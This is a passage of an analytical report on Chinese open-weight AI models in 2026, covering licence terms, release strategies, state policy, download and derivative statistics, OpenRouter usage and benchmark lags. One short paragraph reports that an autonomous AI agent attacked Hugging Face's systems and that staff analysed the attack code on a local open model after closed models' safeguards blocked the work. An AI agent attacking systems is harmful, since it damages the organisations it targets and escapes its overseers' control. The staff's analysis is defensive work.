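| Qwen, 2023 and 2024 | Any with a commercial product | 100 million monthly users | Ask Alibaba for a licence |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Any with a commercial product | 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the name "Kimi K2" |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Sellers of access to models | $20 million in revenue over 12 months | Sign an agreement with Moonshot AI |
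| Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Sellers of access to models or of AI work assistants | $50 million in revenue over 12 months | Obtain a separate licence |

Moonshot AI lowered the revenue threshold in its license from $20 million a month to $20 million a year. The obligation changed from showing a name on the screen to negotiating a contract before any commercial use. The new terms affect fewer kinds of business, though. Under the K3 clause that Willison quotes, a bank or game company can use the model in its own products without permission, whatever its revenue, unless it or an affiliate also sells access to models.

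Most companies that sell access to models probably need to sign an agreement. The newsletter Interconnected called Moonshot AI's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already earned more. On the day the weights came out, seven providers offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot AI. The agreements may have stopped them from charging less, but K3 is so expensive to run that they might not have been able to anyway.

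Alibaba's terms set a higher threshold but cover more businesses, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). They exempt internal use and some single-purpose tools. It's unclear what Alibaba charges for the separate licence. Forkast's *Alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models* describes the charge as a share of revenue, while eWeek mentions only that a licence is required.

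Most people who want to use Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max have to go through a company with the hardware to run them, and the licence conditions apply specifically to those companies.

Alibaba also published a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, under Apache 2.0 two days after the large one, and says a compressed version can run on a laptop. MiniMax had openly released its new video generator, H3, on launch day, 3 August. Both releases went against the spring's trend toward keeping models closed, especially video models.

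### Where the main developers stood at the end of 2026

On 16 November Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without its weights. Only one earlier Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, had been open, although Stan contrasted Qwen4-Max with earlier open Qwen flagships. Alibaba's press release promised smaller open models from the same generation "soon", without giving sizes or a date, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*. Eighteen days later the company published Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has about one seventieth as many parameters as the flagship.

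Some of the other companies that ChinaTalk had described as closed in the spring moved in the opposite direction.

| Developer | Closed models in spring 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.5-Omni | Qwen3.8-Max open under custom terms, Qwen4-Max closed |
| Tencent | Flagship Hunyuan models | Hy4 open under Apache 2.0 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview open |
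| Z.ai | GLM-5-Turbo | GLM-5.4 weights promised |
| ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 | Seed 2.1 closed |

Tencent's change is the clearest, because it released its newest flagship, Hy4, under Apache 2.0, which puts no special conditions on large companies. Baidu's is less certain, because ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview is fairly small by current standards and Baidu could still keep a larger model in the same generation closed, as Alibaba has done.

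Developers now often sell access to a new model for a week or two before releasing its weights. The gap was eleven days for Kimi K3, nine for Qwen3.8-Max, sixteen for Hy4 and about two weeks for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview. During that time, when interest is highest, the developer is the only seller. A count of open models taken on launch day would miss all four. A promise to release weights is therefore some evidence that a model will be open, though weaker evidence than the release itself. Moonshot AI and Alibaba both kept their promises over the summer, but GLM-5.4 and MiniMax's M4 were still closed in early December.

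ByteDance keeps its main commercial models closed but has published others, such as Seed-OSS. Alibaba usually does something similar, selling its best model and offering smaller ones for download. Thorbecke wrote in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, a Bloomberg Opinion column from the spring of 2026, that ByteDance had always kept its models closed, but this overlooks the models it has published.

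### Why developers publish or hold back

The simplest explanation for the closures is money. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs have far less investment than American ones and cannot cover the cost of training by giving models away. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites figures from the software organisation Mozilla showing that open models handle 20 percent of the world's AI use by tokens but bring in 4 percent of the revenue. A token from an open model therefore earns about a sixth as much as one from a closed model, though the ratio for Chinese models may differ from this worldwide figure.

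The dates fit this explanation up to the spring of 2026. Z.ai listed its shares in January, and Thorbecke thought the new shareholders of Z.ai and MiniMax would push them to earn more. Within a few months, Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed. But a need for revenue does not easily explain what happened that summer, when Moonshot AI published its largest model despite having no profitable business to fall back on, while ByteDance, which is much richer, kept its own closed. The K3 licence explains part of this, because it lets Moonshot AI publish a model and still collect money from the companies most likely to profit from it.

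Reputation better explains the 2025 releases. ChinaTalk says Chinese developers won attention abroad by giving away models worse than the best American ones, and spent that year trying to match DeepSeek's success. It adds that an open model attracts interest more easily than a closed one nobody wants to pay for. This would also explain why Tencent, which had used DeepSeek's model in its own products, openly released its flagship model in 2026.

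If companies publish mainly because they are behind, they should close their models as they catch up, but the evidence for this is mixed. Alibaba has kept most of its best models closed, yet it published Qwen3.8-Max when, according to Zhang, Qwen trailed only Anthropic's Claude models on the Arena rankings. Competition may explain the release, since Alibaba promised the weights a week after Moonshot AI published K3, and a closed Qwen would have had to compete with an open model of similar size. But Alibaba kept its next flagship closed even though Moonshot AI released another open model, K3.1 Pro, in October.

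Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gives a different reason for open release. According to Jordamøn, he argues that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing, which Alibaba sells, for their finished products. eWeek similarly describes the August releases as a free 27-billion-parameter model to attract developers and a large one that successful companies eventually have to pay for. Alibaba wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years, which would take annual growth of more than 40 percent. Its cloud revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $4.15 billion, up 18 percent from a year earlier.

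This explanation fits Alibaba's choices over several years, since small models bring in cloud customers to whom it can sell large ones. It fits Tencent and Baidu less well because both kept their flagship models closed until well into 2026, even though they also sell cloud services. It does not apply to DeepSeek, which has no comparable cloud business, and it can't explain why Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max.

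Other writers put more weight on American limits on chip exports. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst interviewed by Zhang, said that the limits had pushed Chinese companies towards efficient models, and that open release let them build a community of developers around those models. Hugging Face also thinks that Chinese companies ended up with similar strategies because they faced similar limits, not because they agreed to cooperate. Luong leaves open whether the strategy is a preference or a necessity. The limits probably do make open release more attractive, since other companies then supply the hardware to run a model. But they were in force throughout 2025 and 2026, so they can't explain why companies closed models in one season and opened them in the next.

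Alibaba also mentioned security when it launched Qwen4-Max, saying it had strengthened its safety measures amid concerns about the cybersecurity risks of open-weight models, according to Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026). Z.ai said it was delaying the release of GLM-5.4's weights because of safety work. The concern is real, because a developer cannot withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous. But Alibaba had kept most of its Max models closed for years before it gave this reason, and it had published one of them only three months earlier. Z.ai's explanation will be easier to judge once it is clear whether the company will publish the weights.

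These decisions had different motives. The need for attention best explains those made in 2025, and the need for revenue best explains those made in spring 2026 and the licences that followed. Alibaba keeps publishing small models, even when it closes the large ones, because it wants to sell cloud services.

### What Beijing has done

Chinese officials have praised open source, but there is much less evidence that they have funded it. State-backed researchers linked open models to national interests before R1. In a 2021 course video that Ding and Xiao describe, a BAAI expert warned that American restrictions on access to language models could become a "technological blockade" and said BAAI had a duty to release its own models.

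According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese government began using the phrase "open source" in policy documents after it saw companies succeeding with open models. The outline of the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which China approved in March 2026, calls for improvements to the country's open-source system but does not connect them to AI. In a People's Daily commentary, the political scientist Zheng Yongnian called Chinese modernisation a kind of "open-source" modernisation.

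Luong says the state has given open models sustained support, while ChinaTalk says money for open-source development has not materialised. Luong's examples suggest that ChinaTalk is closer to the truth. They include offers from Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, and subsidies for customers who pay for API access or buy model licences. Developers of closed models can benefit from all of these, and the customer subsidies may even favour companies that charge for their models.

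Government approval also seems to have had little effect on companies' choices. Alibaba launched its three closed models only weeks after China approved the plan outline, and ChinaTalk expected Beijing to do little about such closures. Thorbecke gives government approval more weight, as one reason Chinese labs would mix open and closed models instead of abandoning open release. That prediction has held so far, but the companies' commercial interests would have led to the same mixture.

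It is less clear whether Beijing has tried to limit open release. ChinaTalk, Luong and Thorbecke mention no such restriction, but all three wrote in March or April 2026. The CAC's filing rules cover services that generate content for the public in China, so they seem to leave companies free to post weights for download. Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent all published very large models between July and November. Any limits officials had placed on open release by then did not stop some of the country's most capable models from coming out.

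## How far Chinese models spread: downloads, derivatives and use

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can count how often people download it, how many derivatives they build from it, and how many tokens it processes on services that publish their traffic. By the spring of 2026, Chinese models led American ones by all three measures. But the reported lead ranges from 8 percent to nearly twelvefold, mostly because researchers and journalists counted different things.

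### What a download is

Hugging Face records a download whenever a computer requests a model's files. The request may come from a researcher trying the model out, but it may also come from a script that fetches the model every morning or an automated test that loads a small model each time a programmer changes some code, so the count can overstate use. It can also understate use, because a company that copies a model to its own servers once and uses it to answer millions of customers counts as one download. The count excludes downloads from other platforms, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and closed models such as ByteDance's Seed 2.1 have no downloads to count.

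Automatic requests can dominate download counts. In the first seven months of 2026, programs downloaded a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 about 1.55 billion times, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report. The model turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines and cannot write text. Thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models dated from 2022 and none from 2026.

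Anyone comparing countries therefore has to either choose which models to count or clean up the download data. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) mainly takes the first approach. It tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and search models like all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It assigns each model to the United States, China or Europe by the headquarters of the organisation that released it.

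European models led at first, thanks to the French company Mistral. American models took the lead in 2024 with Meta's Llama 3, and Chinese models passed them in late July 2025.

| Total downloads since November 2023 | March 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

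Some of the growth in downloads of Chinese models may come from a change of method. Up to July 2025, Lambert and Brand used historical data from Hugging Face and removed abnormal spikes. After that, they used totals recorded by their own program and did not remove spikes. The Chinese lead was only 23 million downloads at the start of August 2025, so nearly all of the 428 million gap opened up after they stopped removing spikes. Automated requests go mostly to small models, where Alibaba's Qwen is strongest, so they probably widened the gap.

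Lambert also runs the ATOM Project, which campaigns for investment in American open models, and a wide Chinese lead helps its case. But the list of tracked models is public, and other researchers also found China ahead.

### Why China's share is 17, 41 or 44 percent

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analyzed Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at the company. To clean the data, the team counted at most one download per user per model per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 models of every kind and 2.2 billion downloads. To reduce the influence of old software, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

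By this measure, American organisations had 27.5 percent of downloads over the whole period and Chinese ones 6.3 percent. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, China had 17.1 percent of downloads and the United States 15.8 percent. DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14 of China's 17.1 percentage points.

These shares credit the uploader of a model's files, who often did not train the model. Community groups compress popular models or convert them to run on home computers, and one of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4 percent of the recent downloads. Individual users and international groups together accounted for 57.6 percent. The year's ten most-downloaded models included a repackaged version of Alibaba's WAN 2.1 video generator and a compressed Qwen model, but neither counted towards China's share. A compressed Llama model was also missing from the American share.

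The 44 percent figure comes from the same project's public dashboard. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported 2.7 billion downloads for China (44.2 percent) and 1.7 billion for the United States (27.9 percent), for models in their first year. Those shares imply a total of about 6.1 billion downloads in 2025, nearly three times what Longpre and colleagues counted in more than five years.

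The dashboard's figures differ from those based on the de-duplicated logs mainly because it uses Hugging Face's public counts, which are less precise. The differences are large, though Longpre and colleagues describe them as slight. Users and international groups also have only a 21 percent share on the dashboard, which suggests that it credits many derivatives to the base model's developer.

The 41 percent figure for China's share of downloads comes from Hugging Face's spring report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5 percent. Hugging Face didn't explain which models it had included. The two shares leave only 22.5 percent for everyone else, although Hugging Face's report attributes about half of all-time downloads to users and groups with no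 clear country. Hugging Face probably either left those uploaders out or credited their models to the country of the base model.

| Source | Models counted | Period | Download rule | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds, under a year old | June 2020 – August 2025 | One per user per model per day | 6.3% | 27.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds, created in the period | August 2024 – August 2025 | One per user per model per day | 17.1% | 15.8% |
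| Dashboard (The Decoder) | All kinds, under a year old | 2025 | Public counts | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face; daily.dev | Not given | February 2025 – February 2026 | Not given | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | November 2023 – March 2026 | Any request | 56% | 35% |

The ratio between the two countries' downloads is easier to compare across sources than their shares. Chinese models have 8 percent more downloads than American ones in the de-duplicated logs for the recent year, and 12 percent more in Hugging Face's spring figures. The lead is nearly 60 percent on the dashboard and in the ATOM data, which both include repeated requests. The smaller leads are probably closer to the balance of human interest. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, as revised for a journal, cautions against treating national download shares as a measure of geopolitical strength or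 commercial value.

Chinese organisations have published much larger totals. Alibaba put Qwen's downloads at more than 3 billion in six months, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Lambert and Brand counted 942 million for Qwen over more than two years, and 154 million in February 2026, when Alibaba released a new generation. Six months at that rate would total less than a third of Alibaba's figure. Alibaba may have included other platforms, or models that Lambert and Brand don't track. Rai compares Alibaba's 3 billion with Hugging Face's figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, so the sevenfold lead over Google is based on figures from two different sources.

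People's Daily cites a still larger number from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, but doesn't explain how the ministry got it. These totals also include downloads within China as well as abroad, and Hugging Face found that people generally use models most in the region where they were developed.

### Small models supply most of the downloads

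Qwen accounts for 82 percent of the Chinese downloads in the ATOM data, and most of its downloads are of small models. Six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, compared with 32.8 million for Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

Small models are downloaded far more than the largest ones. By late May 2026, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, which has two billion parameters, had about 207 million downloads. DeepSeek-R1, the most-downloaded model with more than 250 billion parameters, had 25 million. Across Hugging Face, models with under a billion parameters have had 83 percent of all downloads and those with more than 100 billion have had 1 percent, according to The AI Wire.

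Small models are cheaper to run and easier to build into software, and people who test that software download them repeatedly. Download totals are therefore good evidence that Alibaba makes useful small models and keeps them up to date, but weak evidence about who can train the strongest ones. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, compares the adoption of newer developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai to "a rounding error".

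DeepSeek has 47 percent of the downloads of tracked models with more than 250 billion parameters, the only size group in which Qwen doesn't have a clear lead.

### Adjusting for size

Lambert and Brand devised a Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to compare models of different sizes. They sort models into seven size groups and calculate, for each model:

RAM = the model's downloads after a given number of days ÷ the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size group at the same age

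For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads 60 days after its release. The tenth-ranked model of similar size had about 1.5 million at the same age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored about 4. The comparison uses the tenth-ranked model because a few extremely popular models would distort an average.

| Model | Developer | RAM at successive ages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 19.2 after 7 days, 20.3 after 180 |
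| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 19.4 after 14 days, 11.0 after 60 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 20.2 after 30 days, 7.4 after 90 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 1.6 after 7 days, 9.6 after 90 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax | 4.2 after 7 days, 0.8 after 90 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 4.7 | DeepSeek, Z.ai | Below 1 throughout |

Lambert and Brand take the scores of the two American models as a sign of lasting demand for US-based models. Two models are weak evidence for that, and both are in the group with 100 to 250 billion parameters, where few others have done well. By May, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, while the next most popular model listed in that group had 6.1 million. After a month, GLM-5 had done as well as either American model, in a group where it competed with DeepSeek. The scores do show that an American company can still win users quickly by publishing a strong model in a size that few other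 developers offer.

### Derivatives

Researchers count a model's derivatives on Hugging Face using the "base model" tag, where a person who uploads a fine-tuned model can name its parent. The counts depend on uploaders declaring the parent, and they don't show how much each uploader changed it. A model trained further for months and a compressed copy made in an afternoon each count as one derivative.

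Lambert and Brand counted only derivatives of the models they tracked that had more than five downloads, and excluded copies converted to the formats people use on home computers. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, while Europe's fell from 58 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent. Qwen alone had 69 percent in February 2026, leaving about one percent for all other Chinese developers. Meta still had 11 percent, despite releasing few open models in the previous year. The filter is imperfect, and Lambert and Brand attribute an odd jump in June 2024 to spam.

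Totals for Qwen depend on which derivatives are included. In the spring, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models built on Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models built on Qwen, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, and 82,506 built on Google's models. Alibaba gave a figure of more than 300,000 for Qwen in the August statement that Rai reported.

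The AI Wire's summary mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. If these are among the 151,448 Qwen derivatives, nearly a fifth of the derivatives are repackaged copies. Qwen published only 54 of the conversions, so even these copies show that many other people wanted to use the models.

Chinese developers adapt foreign models too. One of DeepSeek's most popular releases is a 70-billion-parameter model that it made by distilling R1 into Meta's Llama. Lambert and Brand classify models by who released them, so they count its 4.6 million downloads as Chinese, even though Meta trained the base model.

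### Why OpenRouter's figures differ so much

OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, publishes how many tokens each model processes. Unlike the download counts, its figures cover closed models and reflect actual use. But its customers are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models. A company that has settled on OpenAI or Google can buy directly from them, and OpenAI has never ranked first on OpenRouter, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*. Longpre and colleagues considered the platform but didn't use it because its range of models and users was too limited.

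Lambert and Brand estimate that Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent in November 2024 to 72.7 percent in January 2026. But Exame's *Como a IA barata da China tomou conta das empresas* (2026) cites CNBC figures that put the share at only 6 to 13 percent in February.

The two figures are shares of different totals. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on the ten most-used open models of each month, so their percentage leaves out every closed model from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The CNBC percentages cover all models. If Chinese models had 72.7 percent of the top ten's tokens and 6 to 13 percent of all tokens, those ten open models handled about 8 to 18 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. This is a rough estimate because the two figures are from different months.

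Other figures for February look inconsistent with 6 to 13 percent. Chinese models processed 4.12 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 February and American models 2.94 trillion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese AI Model Usage Surpasses US*. That count probably covers only the models on OpenRouter's leaderboard. But Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, also reported that American companies had sent more than 30 percent of their tokens to Chinese models in every week since 8 February, compared with an average of 11 percent over the previous twelve months.

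Both CNBC figures could be right if the lower one describes the first days of February, before a sudden jump. The range of 6 to 13 percent may reflect differences between customers in the United States, Europe and poorer countries, whom the data cover separately. JDN analysed daily figures for the whole platform and estimated that China took a lasting lead around 19 March.

Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 20 percent to 48 percent in the year to the last week of June, while the American share fell from 74 to 32 percent, according to the Japanese technology editor 一色 in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％*. By July, American companies were sending about 60 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). JDN found that free Chinese models made up only about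 10 percent of the platform's traffic, so free access doesn't explain the rise.

### The latest weekly figures

The weekly reports in the Chinese press add up the usage of models on OpenRouter's leaderboard, which had only nine entries in late November. The table compares these sums with the platform's total. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from growth rates reported a week later.

| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Chinese models on the leaderboard | American models on the leaderboard | Chinese share of all tokens, at least | Source |
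|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–11 October | 172 trillion | 86.7 trillion | 19.0 trillion | 50% | Global Times |
| 9–15 November | About 194 trillion | 119.1 trillion | – | 61% | People's Daily |
| 16–22 November | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion | About 19.2 trillion | 53% | Yicai Global |
| 23–29 November | 252 trillion | 165.9 trillion | 13.9 trillion | 66% | etnet |

The figures for the last two weeks come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). The etnet report puts China's total for the final week at 11.9 times the American total, but that ratio covers only models on the leaderboard. Models below it processed another 72 trillion tokens. Even if all of those models were American, Chinese models would have processed almost twice as many tokens as American ones. Under the same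 assumption, the two countries would have been nearly equal in the October week.

Counting only the most-used models can make the Chinese share look very high. In mid-November, seven Chinese models had 89 percent of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's top ten, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*, while the Chinese models on the leaderboard had about 50 to 60 percent of all tokens.

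DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 now accounts for much of the Chinese total. It processed 100 trillion tokens in the last week of November, about 40 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter. Tencent's Hy4 flash was second with 26.6 trillion.

Chinese models' share of spending is smaller than their share of tokens because they charge less. OpenRouter's Justin Summerville told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the leading American ones, as Quartz reported. At those prices, a customer who sent two-thirds of its tokens to Chinese models and the rest to American ones would spend between 17 and 44 percent of its budget on the Chinese models. The number of tokens needed for the same work also varies. According to OhmyNews, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max uses nearly half as many tokens per attempt as before on tests of multi-step tasks, so a more efficient model can look less popular when use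 is measured in tokens.

OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. People's Daily reports that China alone uses more than 500 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenRouter processed in the entire last week of November.

The finance company Ramp tracks what its business customers in the United States pay for. Of those that bought any AI in July 2026, 6.1 percent paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 percent in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. Ramp counts companies rather than tokens, so its figure could understate the use of open models if a few companies use them heavily. But Chinese models were much less common among American businesses than among OpenRouter's customers.

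### Use that the counts miss

When a company runs an open model on its own machines, these figures record only a download or two. Hugging Face ran a model this way in 2026, after an autonomous AI agent attacked its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. They finished the analysis with a compressed copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own computers, according to The AI Wire.

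Companies may also sell an adapted model under a new name. On 19 March 2026 the American company Cursor, maker of a popular AI programming tool, announced Composer 2, which it described as a top-class coding model. Within a day, a developer found an identifier for Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's open model, in the tool's network traffic. A Cursor executive confirmed the connection within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the company should have disclosed the base model. According to 一色, Cursor also built the next version, Composer 2.5, on K2.5 and said so at launch.

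Cursor trained K2.5 extensively to make Composer 2.5, reportedly devoting 85 percent of the model's total compute to further training and reinforcement learning. If the remaining 15 percent was Moonshot AI's original training, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot had. Cursor charged a tenth as much per token for Composer 2.5 as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.7.

In late 2025 AI Singapore, the Singapore government's AI programme, released Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages that it built on Qwen in collaboration with Alibaba. The programme was open about using Qwen from the start. People's Daily reports that the model supports 119 languages and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The token count almost certainly refers to Alibaba's training of the base model, because it is about 120 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 and far more than an adaptation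 needs.

American companies have also released open models adapted from Chinese ones. Hugging Face found in its summer report that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire. The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia published more new open models than anyone else, over 200 each, partly to demonstrate their hardware. Some of the large releases may therefore be Chinese models converted for a particular chip, with little new training.

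American developers who wanted a large open model to build on in 2026 usually chose a Chinese one, although American companies can also train models of this size, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

### What reuse passes on

A company that downloads an open model avoids the most expensive part of development and can learn a good deal from adapting the model. Cursor's staff ran a large reinforcement-learning programme on K2.5, and the skills involved carry over to other models.

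Downloaded models usually come without their training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with published training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Downloading a model also doesn't give users the chips needed to train one, or the experience of keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks. AI Singapore can improve its model's Malay or Thai without learning how Alibaba chose and cleaned 36 trillion tokens of text.

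The difference matters most when the base model becomes outdated. Cursor can keep training K2.5 for as long as it likes, but it can only move to a stronger base by training one itself or finding another developer willing to publish or license one.

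## How capable the models are: benchmark and government tests

In 2026 the best Chinese models came close to the best American ones in votes by users, but they were mostly four to eight months behind on indexes that combine many tests and on US government tests, some of which use unpublished tasks. Usage figures are weaker evidence of capability, since Chinese models are popular partly because they are cheap.

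### Votes on Arena

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors vote without knowing which two models they are comparing. Arena turns the votes into scores on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. By the standard Elo formula, a model that leads another by d points should win this share of their comparisons:

share won = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index put the best American model at 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one at 1,464. With that 39-point lead, voters should prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be a tie.

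The AI Index gives the same gap as 2.7 percent, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, voters' choices would be the same but the gap would be 8.4 percent, and if it added 1,000, the gap would be 1.6 percent.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better still when it came out in July. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding test, in which voters compare web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also finished above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking.

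Visitors' votes show fairly well whether people like a model's answers, but they are a poor test of difficult tasks because most visitors can't check a long proof or a large program. When two models both handle an ordinary request well, voters split almost evenly, even if one model is far stronger on difficult tasks.

### A common scale for many tests

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, can be much harder than the requests people type into Arena. But developers report different benchmarks for different models, so a simple average would be unfair. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead uses item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

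*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), explains how Epoch's researchers rate models on a single capability scale. They estimate each benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and its slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. They then assign each model the capability that best predicts its actual scores. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has about 126 points and GPT-5 from August 2025 has 150.

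### From points to months

Epoch AI measures the capability lag, which is how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have now. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score and finds when the leading American model last had the same score or a lower one, treating models within one point as equal. It found an average lag of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

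Small changes in the scores can change the estimated lag. In Epoch's data from the end of 2025, the best Chinese model had about 145.3 points and OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, had 146.8, so the lag on 1 December 2025 was about seven and a half months. In the May 2026 version of the index, DeepSeek-V3.2 had risen by almost two points to 146.5, within a point of o3. By the same rule, the lag on 1 December would then have been less than six months.

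This happens because developers release models in steps. A Chinese model usually falls between two American ones, so an analyst can measure the lag from the weaker one, from the stronger one, or as the distance between trend lines drawn through each country's best models. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 155.5 from the test results available then. That score fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, which put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months.

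All these figures measure past lags. It is harder to estimate how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model, because that depends on how fast they improve. By scaling01's trend line, Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, around March 2027. That lag of 11 months would be about twice the past one. The projection also relies on a score for Mythos Preview converted from Anthropic's own scale.

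A more recent estimate from Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones. This is similar to comparing Chinese models with American ones, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Epoch found that open models were four months behind on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It used a generous rule, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the researchers' re-estimates of the two scores. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

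Over the same five months, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equals about seven months of progress. The same data can therefore yield lag estimates of four, six or seven months.

### CAISI's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests open models by downloading their weights and running them on its own servers. It scores them using item response theory, on an Elo-like scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

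On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It scored 800, close to GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so if DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. This gap is much larger than Arena's 56 percent implies, although the two scales use the same formula.

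The gap was much wider on some tests than on others:

| Test | Subject | Tasks published? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
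| FrontierScience | Science problems | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |

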